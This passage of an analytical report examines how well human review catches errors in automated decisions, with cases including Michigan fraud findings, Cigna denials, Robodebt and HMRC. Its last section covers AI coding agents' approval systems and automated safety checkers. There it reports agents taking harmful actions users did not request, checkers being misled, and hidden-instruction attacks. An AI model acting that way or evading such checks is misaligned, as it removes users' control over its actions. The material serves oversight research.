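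The counts in the table don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, although the Queensland Audit Office presents them as insight into the programme's accuracy. The last stage stopped 23,000 cases, possibly because the revenue office is strict, the company is careless, or the evidence was often too unclear to support a fine. The transport department also audits the system weekly to check that the AI's results are consistent with human assessments. These audits can reveal a failing camera or a bad software update, but not a mistake that the software and the people both make.

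Queensland lets the software dismiss a case but not punish anyone, like the one-sided insurance rules described earlier. A wrong dismissal does not harm the driver. Drivers are wrongly fined only if the company's reviewer and the revenue office's staff both repeat the software's mistake, and they can still contest the fine in court.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to accuse people of fraud, sometimes with no human involvement before the finding took effect. The stakes were higher than in a refund dispute because the agency imposed financial penalties on people who had recently lost their jobs. It later re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

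| How the agency made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 34,000 of the automated findings and 9,900 of those that had gone to an investigator. An Associated Press (2017) report from May gives a higher error rate of 93%, but for an earlier batch of just over 20,000 fully automated cases. The 85% figure from August covers about twice as many.

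Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them during the weeks they claimed benefits. For instance, someone could earn all of a quarter's wages in January, lose the job and honestly claim benefits in March. An investigator could settle this by asking the employer for the weekly figures, which the program didn't have.

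The difference between 85% and 44% is consistent with investigators having corrected many errors, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the agency did not refer cases at random. It may have referred those with better evidence of fraud or larger penalties. The figures also include only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so they leave out any case where an investigator prevented a mistaken penalty by clearing the person.

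The figures are consistent with very different catch rates, depending on how many of the cases referred to investigators were wrong. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 were wrong, the same rate as in the automated group. If the investigators confirmed all 150 real frauds and cleared 732 of the 850 innocent people, 118 of the 268 remaining findings (44%) would be wrong, and the catch rate would be 86%. If the agency instead referred stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong, the investigators could have approved every one and produced the same reversal rate with a catch rate of zero.

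Either way, thousands of wrong accusations got through a process that included a person. In every one of these cases, officials could accurately have described the process as "computer-initiated and investigator-reviewed."

The agency conducted this large re-examination itself, after public criticism and under new leaders who had promised to restore trust, which could have made its staff more willing to reverse findings. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency stopped fully automating fraud findings in August 2015 and had since allowed only trained staff to make them.

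### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The times reported for Cigna's doctors are easier to interpret than an override rate. According to ProPublica, the company's system let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The 300,000 denials described earlier, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, add up to 100 hours of work over two months for all the doctors combined. At ten minutes per file, the same claims would have taken 50,000 hours.

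One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she spent all 160 working hours on them, she had less than ten seconds for each. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor describes submitting denials in batches of 50, at about ten seconds per batch. A doctor working at that speed cannot consider each patient individually.

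Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna defended the software as a standard review similar to those of other insurers. Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit filed in July 2023 argued that state law required the company to review each case individually. Cigna's defence is reasonable if a plan doesn't cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, because software can apply that rule and a doctor who reads the whole file may have nothing to add. But in that case the software is making the decision, and the doctor's signature misleads the patient about how the company reached it. If the denial does depend on medical judgment, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to exercise it.

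The reported times don't show how many of the denials were wrong. The 300,000 claims include only those the doctors denied, so that number can't show how often they rejected the system's suggestion. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the doctors did not check each claim individually before approving the denial. An organisation can use its own time records in the same way. Very short times rule out a proper review, but long ones don't prove that one took place, since a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it.

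### How working conditions produce approval without examination

Organisations often introduce a system to save staff time, then set each reviewer a quota of cases, assuming that most cases need little attention. In Poland, the reform added profiling to counsellors' work without solving the staff shortage. At first, counsellors had to profile everyone already registered as unemployed as well as new registrants. The pressure was therefore greatest when they had the least experience with the software and most needed to learn where it failed.

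The effort of overriding a profile makes this worse. If a Polish counsellor needed three minutes to write a justification, a single override would have lengthened an average interview by more than half, while accepting the profile added no time. The warning that the system registered changes also made overriding personally riskier, because the log showed no difference between accepting a wrong profile and accepting a right one. Under these conditions, a counsellor has a reason to override only glaring mistakes and may let many smaller ones stand.

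An organisation could ask for a reason in every case, as described earlier. It could also make disagreement easier by letting the reviewer tick the fact that looks wrong and send the file to a colleague with more time. This adds work for the colleague, and some reviewers may use it to get rid of difficult files, but it removes the incentive to accept a result that the reviewer doubts.

Reviewers also need to know what a recommendation is based on. The Polish ministry refused to disclose how the software calculated its scores until a court ruled otherwise in 2016. A counsellor who sees only "third profile" has to reconsider the whole case to find a mistake. If the screen also shows that the score depends heavily on two refused job offers, the counsellor can ask why the person refused them. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy in the laboratory, but they are more useful when the reviewer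 can phone someone to check them.

Training can also lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska quote official materials that allowed Polish counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy" between a person's attitude and answers. The materials also presented unemployed people as likely to give false answers to obtain services. Counsellors with this training would be looking for dishonest applicants and might not notice an honest one whom the questionnaire had misjudged.

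Finally, reviewers may lose practice at deciding without the system, like the clerks in the earlier example who fell out of the habit of investigating, and new staff may never learn how. None of the records from Poland, Queensland, Michigan or Cigna measures this loss. The loss matters most when a system fails. When Michigan stopped its automated fraud findings, the agency needed people who could investigate every case. An organisation that has used its staff only to approve results may have nobody who can take over.

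### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by seeding errors, or giving reviewers some cases where it knows the right answer and the recommendation is wrong. A shop could take an old dispute in which the carrier eventually found the parcel at its depot, remove the outcome from the file, and send it to a clerk with a recommendation to refuse the refund. The clerk would see it among the day's real cases, and the software would stop the clerk's decision from reaching any customer.

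If the clerks correct 120 of 200 seeded errors, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. If they correct 12 of 20, the estimate is still 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 40% or close to 80%. A small shop would therefore have to collect results over several months. It should also include old cases with correct recommendations, because a clerk who rejects everything would catch every seeded error.

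Airports use the same idea for staff who check luggage by X-ray. The machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to a scan of a real bag, and the screener is then told that it was a test. This gives screeners immediate feedback and regular practice at recognising something that almost never appears in real luggage. Refund clerks could benefit in the same way if their system makes few errors for them to catch.

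Seeding has two main weaknesses. It tests only the kinds of error that the organisation already knows about, so reviewers may catch most of the seeded errors and still miss a new kind of fault. If the test cases are too frequent or too easy to recognise, reviewers will look carefully at those and treat the rest as before. A shop whose system is wrong in 3% of cases could add one seeded error per 100 cases without making errors seem much more common than they are.

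### Blind second decisions

An organisation can find errors of unknown kinds by having a second person decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases where the first reviewer accepted the recommendation, since those contain all the errors that review has missed.

In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 9,900 of 10,000 recommendations. Suppose the organisation draws 500 of the accepted recommendations at random, and second reviewers correctly identify 20 as wrong. That 4% error rate suggests about 400 missed errors among all the accepted recommendations. If all 100 overrides were useful, the first reviewers caught an estimated 100 of about 500 errors, or 20%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the catch rate could be between about 14% and 28%. By examining only 500 extra cases, the organisation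 has learned that its reviewers miss most errors, which it could not have learned from the 1% override rate.

The estimate depends on the second decision being right. When the two reviewers disagree, the first may have been correct, so someone has to look for further evidence, perhaps by contacting the customer. They may also agree because both made the same mistake. A second reviewer can't recover facts that the first learned in a conversation and didn't write down, so a proper test in the Polish job centres would have required another counsellor to interview the person again.

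Queensland already has two people at the revenue office review each potential offence. With little extra work, the office could measure how often they disagree if each recorded a decision before learning the other's. Their agreement is much less informative if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the fine. Michigan's re-examination produced second decisions on a very large scale, but its staff knew that the agency had already made the findings and that critics had attacked them.

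### Cases decided without the AI

Seeded errors and second decisions show how many mistakes reviewers miss, but not whether reviewers would have done better without the recommendation. An organisation can test this by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, say 2%, and later comparing the outcomes with those of the other cases. The AI can still process these cases in the background, so the organisation can also see how often the AI alone would have been right. Reviewers also keep some practice at deciding from scratch, although 2% of cases may be too few to maintain a difficult skill.

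Hiding the recommendation is easiest to justify when a wrong decision can be reversed with little trouble. A shop could hide recommendations about refunds at almost no risk. An agency that believes its tool prevents serious harm might hesitate to withhold it from anyone. But the child-protection and bail trials described earlier both withheld scores in some cases, so withholding is possible even where the stakes are high.

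A version of the same test would address the largest gap in Queensland's figures. In 2024, the software dismissed about 205.7 million assessments. If people checked a random 10,000 of these and found one offence, the best estimate would be about 20,000 missed offences in the year, but the true number could be anywhere from about 500 to 115,000, which is roughly the number of fines issued. A useful estimate would need a much larger sample. The transport department might reasonably decide that looking for missed offences isn't worth the cost, and spend the money on checking a sample of fines instead, since a wrongly fined driver has more to lose.

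Results of this kind are public for the child-protection and bail trials, where researchers designed and published the comparison. The figures for Poland, Queensland, Michigan and Cigna come from ordinary administrative counts, a retrospective review and internal company documents, not from seeded errors, blind second decisions or cases randomly chosen to be decided without the software. An organisation that runs such tests may be reluctant to publish a low catch rate, because anyone whose case its reviewers approved could cite it to ask for a new decision.

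## Records of appeals: how often wrong decisions are reversed

An organisation that lets an AI system make reversible decisions assumes that someone will find and undo the system's mistakes. Few organisations publish audits, so that person is often the one harmed by the mistake. Public records on social media platforms and American health insurers show that few people appeal, but those who do often win.

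### From a wrong decision to a remedy

The shop's system automatically refused a refund to the customer whose headphones never arrived. To recover everything she lost through the mistake, she has to learn of the refusal, understand what is wrong with it, appeal before the deadline, reach someone who can change the result, win, and then be compensated in full. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies only to the customers who got through the row above.

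| Step | Share who get through | Left of 1,000 wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal | 90% | 900 |
| Understands what went wrong | 70% | 630 |
| Appeals in time | 30% | 189 |
| Reaches someone with authority | 90% | 170 |
| Wins | 80% | 136 |
| Recovers the full loss | 90% | 122 |

If only wrongly refused customers appeal, the shop can truthfully report that 80% of the appeals its staff decided succeeded. But 88% of the customers it wronged never recover their full loss.

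Getting more customers to appeal would help more than improving decisions on appeal. If staff granted every deserving appeal, 153 customers would recover everything, compared with 245 if twice as many customers appealed and staff were no more generous than before.

Appeals in this example reverse about 14% of wrong refusals. At that rate, having a clerk check proposed refusals would just about pay for itself, according to the formula in the theory section.

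### Suspended accounts and removed posts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest a moderation decision through the platform's own complaint system and, if they lose, go to a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the law took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

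More recent figures come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the fashion marketplace SHEIN. These differences could reflect how sound the first decisions were or how readily complaints staff reverse them. Staff at a platform with a high rate, for example, might concede almost every complaint because doing so takes little effort.

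Users contest only a small part of what platforms decide. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million records that eight large social platforms filed in the same half-year, one for each action affecting a user. Four of the eight (TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube) decided about 37.7 million complaints and reversed about 13 million decisions, equal to roughly 6% and 2% of all the recorded actions. These ratios are approximate, because some complaints concern earlier decisions or posts that a platform declined to remove. Many of the uncontested actions were presumably correct or too trivial to argue about, but the filings don't show how many were wrong.

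The filings also can't show whether automated decisions go wrong more often than human ones. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research that found contradictions in disclosures by X, Facebook and Instagram. In their periodic reports, the companies described heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their entries in the EU's database of individual decisions did not label the actions as fully automated.

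Very few users take their complaints to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, so their own complaint reviews may be very poor.

Much of the 85.5% may instead come from cases that users won by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed material, and the centre found for the user by default. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could examine. Counting the defaults as decisions against the platforms would raise that figure to 88%.

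Even the 59% mostly reflects complaints about posts that platforms had left up. The centre reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible cases about suspended accounts, so most people who contested a suspension never got an independent review. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it did review.

Winning an appeal does not guarantee a remedy. Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe do not bind the platforms, which don't consistently report whether they have carried them out. The centre took 65 days on average to decide. In one case, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Facebook restored it the following March. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also identifies the platforms' limited participation and information-sharing as weaknesses of the system. Some of these researchers work for another dispute body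 and have an interest in its success.

### Denied medical treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Some insurers use software to reject requests or claims, as in the batches of denials that Cigna's doctors signed, but the public figures do not separate denials that involved AI from other denials. The stakes are also often more than moderate, since waiting months for an operation may cause a patient lasting harm. The figures are still useful because they include the number of denials and the share that patients appealed.

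KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers privately run plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed. That amounts to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

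How well appeals worked depends on how many of those 3.6 million denials were wrong, which nobody has measured. The table counts each reversed denial as wrong and each upheld one as right.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share corrected by appeals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 million | 100% |
| 10% | 0.74 million | 51% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among appealed denials | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

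The first row is implausible because it assumes that every wronged patient appealed. The last row is probably too pessimistic because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. An insurer or regulator could narrow the range by having doctors review a few hundred randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed.

Some reversals may not correct a mistake. If a doctor's office leaves a test result out of its request and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the request and to grant the appeal. The patient has still waited for care that the plan should have covered.

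KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for 2025, but only for the largest insurers, so they can't show whether appeals succeeded less often than in 2024.

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
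| Federal marketplace (individual buyers) | 18% | 43% |

The difference between the plans may partly reflect what happens after a failed appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients in the other two groups get no automatic outside medical review. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. The plans also differ in their patients and in the treatments that need approval, so the comparison is only suggestive.

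Insurers typically answered a standard request within about a day. The figures do not include how long appeals took. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the 2024 calculation can't be repeated for 2025.

### Child benefit stopped because of travel records

In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives the outcomes of nearly all these cases. The records were details passengers give airlines before flying. They included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it, and missed the return of people who flew out but came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry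 as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother recorded on a flight while she was in hospital with sepsis.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments manually. However, the staff had lost their main way to check the data before payments stopped. In a 2024 pilot, experienced officers first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, and removed 527 of 4,183 people from the process before suspending payments. For the wider launch, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process.

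By April 2026, HMRC had accepted 14,156 of the claimants (59%) as eligible and found 38% ineligible. The rest were undecided. Either figure could be somewhat wrong. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had moved abroad. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 38% may include eligible parents who never opened the letter or gave up on replying.

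To reply, claimants had to fill in a form, and HMRC believes that most received the longer version, which had 14 pages and 73 questions. According to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, one father lost his payments because of a five-day family holiday in Vienna two years earlier, even though the family had flown back to the airport they left from.

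HMRC suspended the payments between August and October 2025. It had closed 76% of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, when about 1,000 eligible claimants were still waiting. It could not tell the auditors how long the average claimant went without money.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but this did not make up for the stress or for weeks without the income. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. HMRC pointed to the low numbers of complaints and compensation payments when discussing claimants' experience. Those numbers are weak evidence that few people suffered, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and some may not have known they could ask.

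Formal complaints also failed to reveal the problem at the time. Complaints about child benefit did not rise that autumn, even though most of the suspended claimants turned out to be eligible. HMRC learned of the problem from the growing number of phone calls and from members of parliament.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants at least a month to respond before it suspends a payment. The delay costs little compared with what the programme saves. At 2026–27 rates, one more month of benefit for the 9,010 people found ineligible would have cost about £1 million if each had one child and £1.8 million if each had two, while HMRC estimates its gross savings from the 2025 cases at £60 million.

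### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from people instead of stopping their payments. Its software used simple data matching, not machine learning, to compare the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

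The averaging produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The system spread her income over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and flagged her as having worked while claiming. Michigan's fraud program made a similar mistake with quarterly wages.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Effectively all the debts based on income averaging were unlawful, because annual income alone could not prove a debt. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the government had not established by how much.

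Individual appeals exposed the fault as early as 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level. Those who appealed won, but the system kept sending debt notices to others on the same basis. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and announced refunds in May 2020, by which time some people had waited more than three years.

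The refunds returned the money collected, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from people who lived for years in fear of debts they did not owe, and from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. An official looking only at the accounts might have classed the decisions as reversible, because the government could pay the money back.

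### Who appeals and who does not

Customers who wrongly receive a refund do not appeal. Engineers who used successful appeals to correct the refund system would therefore make it more generous with each round of corrections, even if it was not too strict to begin with.

The Digital Services Act reduces this bias by letting people who report a post contest the platform's decision to leave it up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 63% of such cases that it could examine, compared with 52% for removals. The remedy works because victims or witnesses can see harmful posts. It would not work for wrongly paid refunds, which nobody outside the shop sees.

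Appeals also favour people with time, confidence and good records. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan argue that learning about a programme, gathering documents and coping with the stress are hardest for people with the fewest resources. On the travel-data forms, some claimants were asked for bank statements, medical letters and old tickets. A salaried parent with well-kept records could find these in an evening, but a parent who had recently moved house or was caring for a sick child might not find them in a month.

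When some groups appeal less often than others, records of appeals can give a false picture of whom a system's mistakes affect. Suppose the refund system wrongly refuses 100 customers who write fluent English and 100 who do not. If 40 of the first group appeal but only five of the second, it will appear from the shop's records that fluent writers suffer eight times as many mistakes.

A platform can also discourage appeals by punishing weak ones. The Digital Services Act allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly make unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all at YouTube. Some of these users may have been filing complaints in bulk, which delays everyone else's. But a user who has lost one complaint may not risk a second.

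### Random audits and automatic re-examination

A random audit avoids these biases because the organisation chooses the cases. Suppose the refund system refuses 10,000 requests, 500 of them wrongly. At the rates in the first table, appeals would reverse 68 of those 500. An auditor who examined 500 refusals at random would find only about 25 errors, so the audit would help fewer customers, at a higher cost each. But it would show that roughly 3% to 7% of all refusals were wrong, which the shop couldn't learn from its appeals. A second sample, drawn from the payments, would reveal errors that no customer would report.

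An auditor, like the second reviewers described earlier, may need evidence from outside the file. In the travel-data cases, an auditor who saw only the airline records would have agreed with many of the wrong suspensions. Payroll records or a phone call could have exposed the fault.

Once an organisation knows why a decision was wrong, it can search its other decisions for the same fault and correct them without waiting for appeals. HMRC did this when it reintroduced the payroll check in a simpler form in late October 2025. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments, 38% of those it eventually accepted as eligible. The National Audit Office notes that the simpler check was less thorough and tended to favour claimants, so HMRC may have restored a few payments by mistake.

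An organisation can use successful appeals to find other wrong decisions. In the earlier example, a driver's false delivery records caused 20 wrong refusals. At the rates in the first table, about three of those customers would win an appeal. If the shop treats these as three separate disputes, the other 17 customers are left without their money. If the appeals clerk records the driver's name each time, the shop can notice the pattern and re-examine all 25 refusals involving his parcels. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the first tribunal rulings because the government did not apply them to other people's debts.

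Automatic re-examination finds only errors that show up in data the organisation already holds. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed, so a self-employed parent whose child benefit HMRC had wrongly stopped still had to phone or send in evidence.

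## AI agents at work: approvals, interruptions and undone changes

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and chooses each action based on the previous one. A reviewer has one thing to check when an AI recommends a refund, but an agent that handles the whole dispute might look up the order, read the carrier's records, write to the customer and issue the refund. The shop has to decide which steps a person should review before the agent takes them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of letting it grow with the agent's abilities. Most published data are about agents that write software, because programmers were the first to use agents widely.

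### Reversible steps, irreversible tasks

Programmers usually keep their code under version control, which stores every earlier version of each file. If an agent ruins a file, a developer can restore yesterday's version in seconds, often before anyone outside the team is affected. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. A payment to a customer falls between the two, since the shop can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it.

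A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. Suppose a shop asks an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent copies the customer records to a cheaper database, switches the website to the copy, deletes the original, and shortens the time the shop keeps backups from 30 days to one. An engineer could undo any of these steps on the same day, if necessary by restoring a backup. Two days later, the last backup of the original is gone, along with any records the agent failed to copy. Someone who reviewed the four steps one at a time might have seen no reason to reject any of them.

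Few agent actions are irreversible, but a long task has a higher chance of including one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's AI model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain tasks. Claude saw each action in isolation and could not always tell real actions from tests.

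Agents also make review harder to study. With single recommendations, researchers can use saved cases to calculate what would have happened if people had reviewed more or fewer of them. *READY or Not* points out that this doesn't work when a person steps in halfway through a task, because the agent would have acted differently from then on. Researchers have to run or simulate the task again.

### What people do with approval requests

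Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, so one task could produce dozens of requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which list what it intends to do before it starts.

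Like a low override rate, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most requests are for harmless commands. The difference in approval rates between plans and single actions doesn't prove it either, because a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

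The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, so the human check would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

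This is direct evidence that repeated approval wears down attention, but the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a practice environment could do damage. Anthropic also sells the product and ran the comparison when it wanted to make automatic approval the default. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless ones.

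Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

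Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions, most of which allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some actions may therefore go without human review even at a company that requires approval of every one.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

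Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when something looks wrong. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

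Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical because, on its reading of the same figures, experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

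The reasons for interrupting support some of that scepticism. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In other cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow or because they had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

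When an agent's work is slow and reversible, replacing approvals with interruptions looks like a different kind of oversight. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it after a minute and restore the old version, with little lost. But a clerk who sees an agent send the wrong letter can only stop the next one, so when actions take effect at once and can't be undone, fewer approvals mean less oversight, however closely the user watches.

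People also appear less involved in more complicated work. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, an agent asks only when it registers some doubt, so its questions don't protect against confident mistakes.

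Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action, because such laws would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports it for routine actions. The data are not evidence against requiring approval for the rare irreversible ones. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

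### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

The automated checks first sort actions by risk. In the version Anthropic describes, the agent may read files freely. It may also edit files within the project, because users can review and undo those edits through version control. A separate AI model, called a classifier, examines any other action that no standing permission covers. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and involve the user.

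OpenAI's equivalent for its programming agent, Codex, applies when the agent needs to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act without permission. A second agent then decides whether to allow the action. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, so people had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

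The reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests it received, compared with 97% for Claude Code's human users. Tests with known dangerous actions are a better guide than approval rates to how well each kind of reviewer works.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's human testers | 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's check | The same 1,053 commands | 89% |
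| Anthropic's check, earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 83% |
| OpenAI's check | Artificial cases of similar overreach | 90.3% |

Only the top two rows are directly comparable, because the other tests used different actions. The test with real actions is the most realistic but the smallest. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

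Anthropic's check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. Taken at face value, these figures make the check about 200 times as likely to stop a dangerous action as a harmless one. By the formula in the theory section, it would reduce total harm if at least one action in about 200 were dangerous and both kinds of error were equally harmful. In practice, a wrongly blocked action usually only requires another attempt, while a wrongly approved one may delete a database, so the check can be worthwhile even if dangerous actions are much rarer.

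Anthropic concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for users who read every request carefully. It compares favourably with the review that typical users give. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that their check is no guarantee. It examines only the actions that reach the edge of the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it. Attackers can also try to steer an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and no check reliably stops every such attempt.

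A subtler problem is that the agent and its checker may fail on the same tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) shows why their average error rates can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and its checker misses 10% of mistakes. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets through in 1% of tasks. Now suppose a tenth of tasks are hard for both, so that both error rates are 55% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. Averaged over all tasks, both rates are still 10%, but mistakes get through in about 3.3% of tasks.

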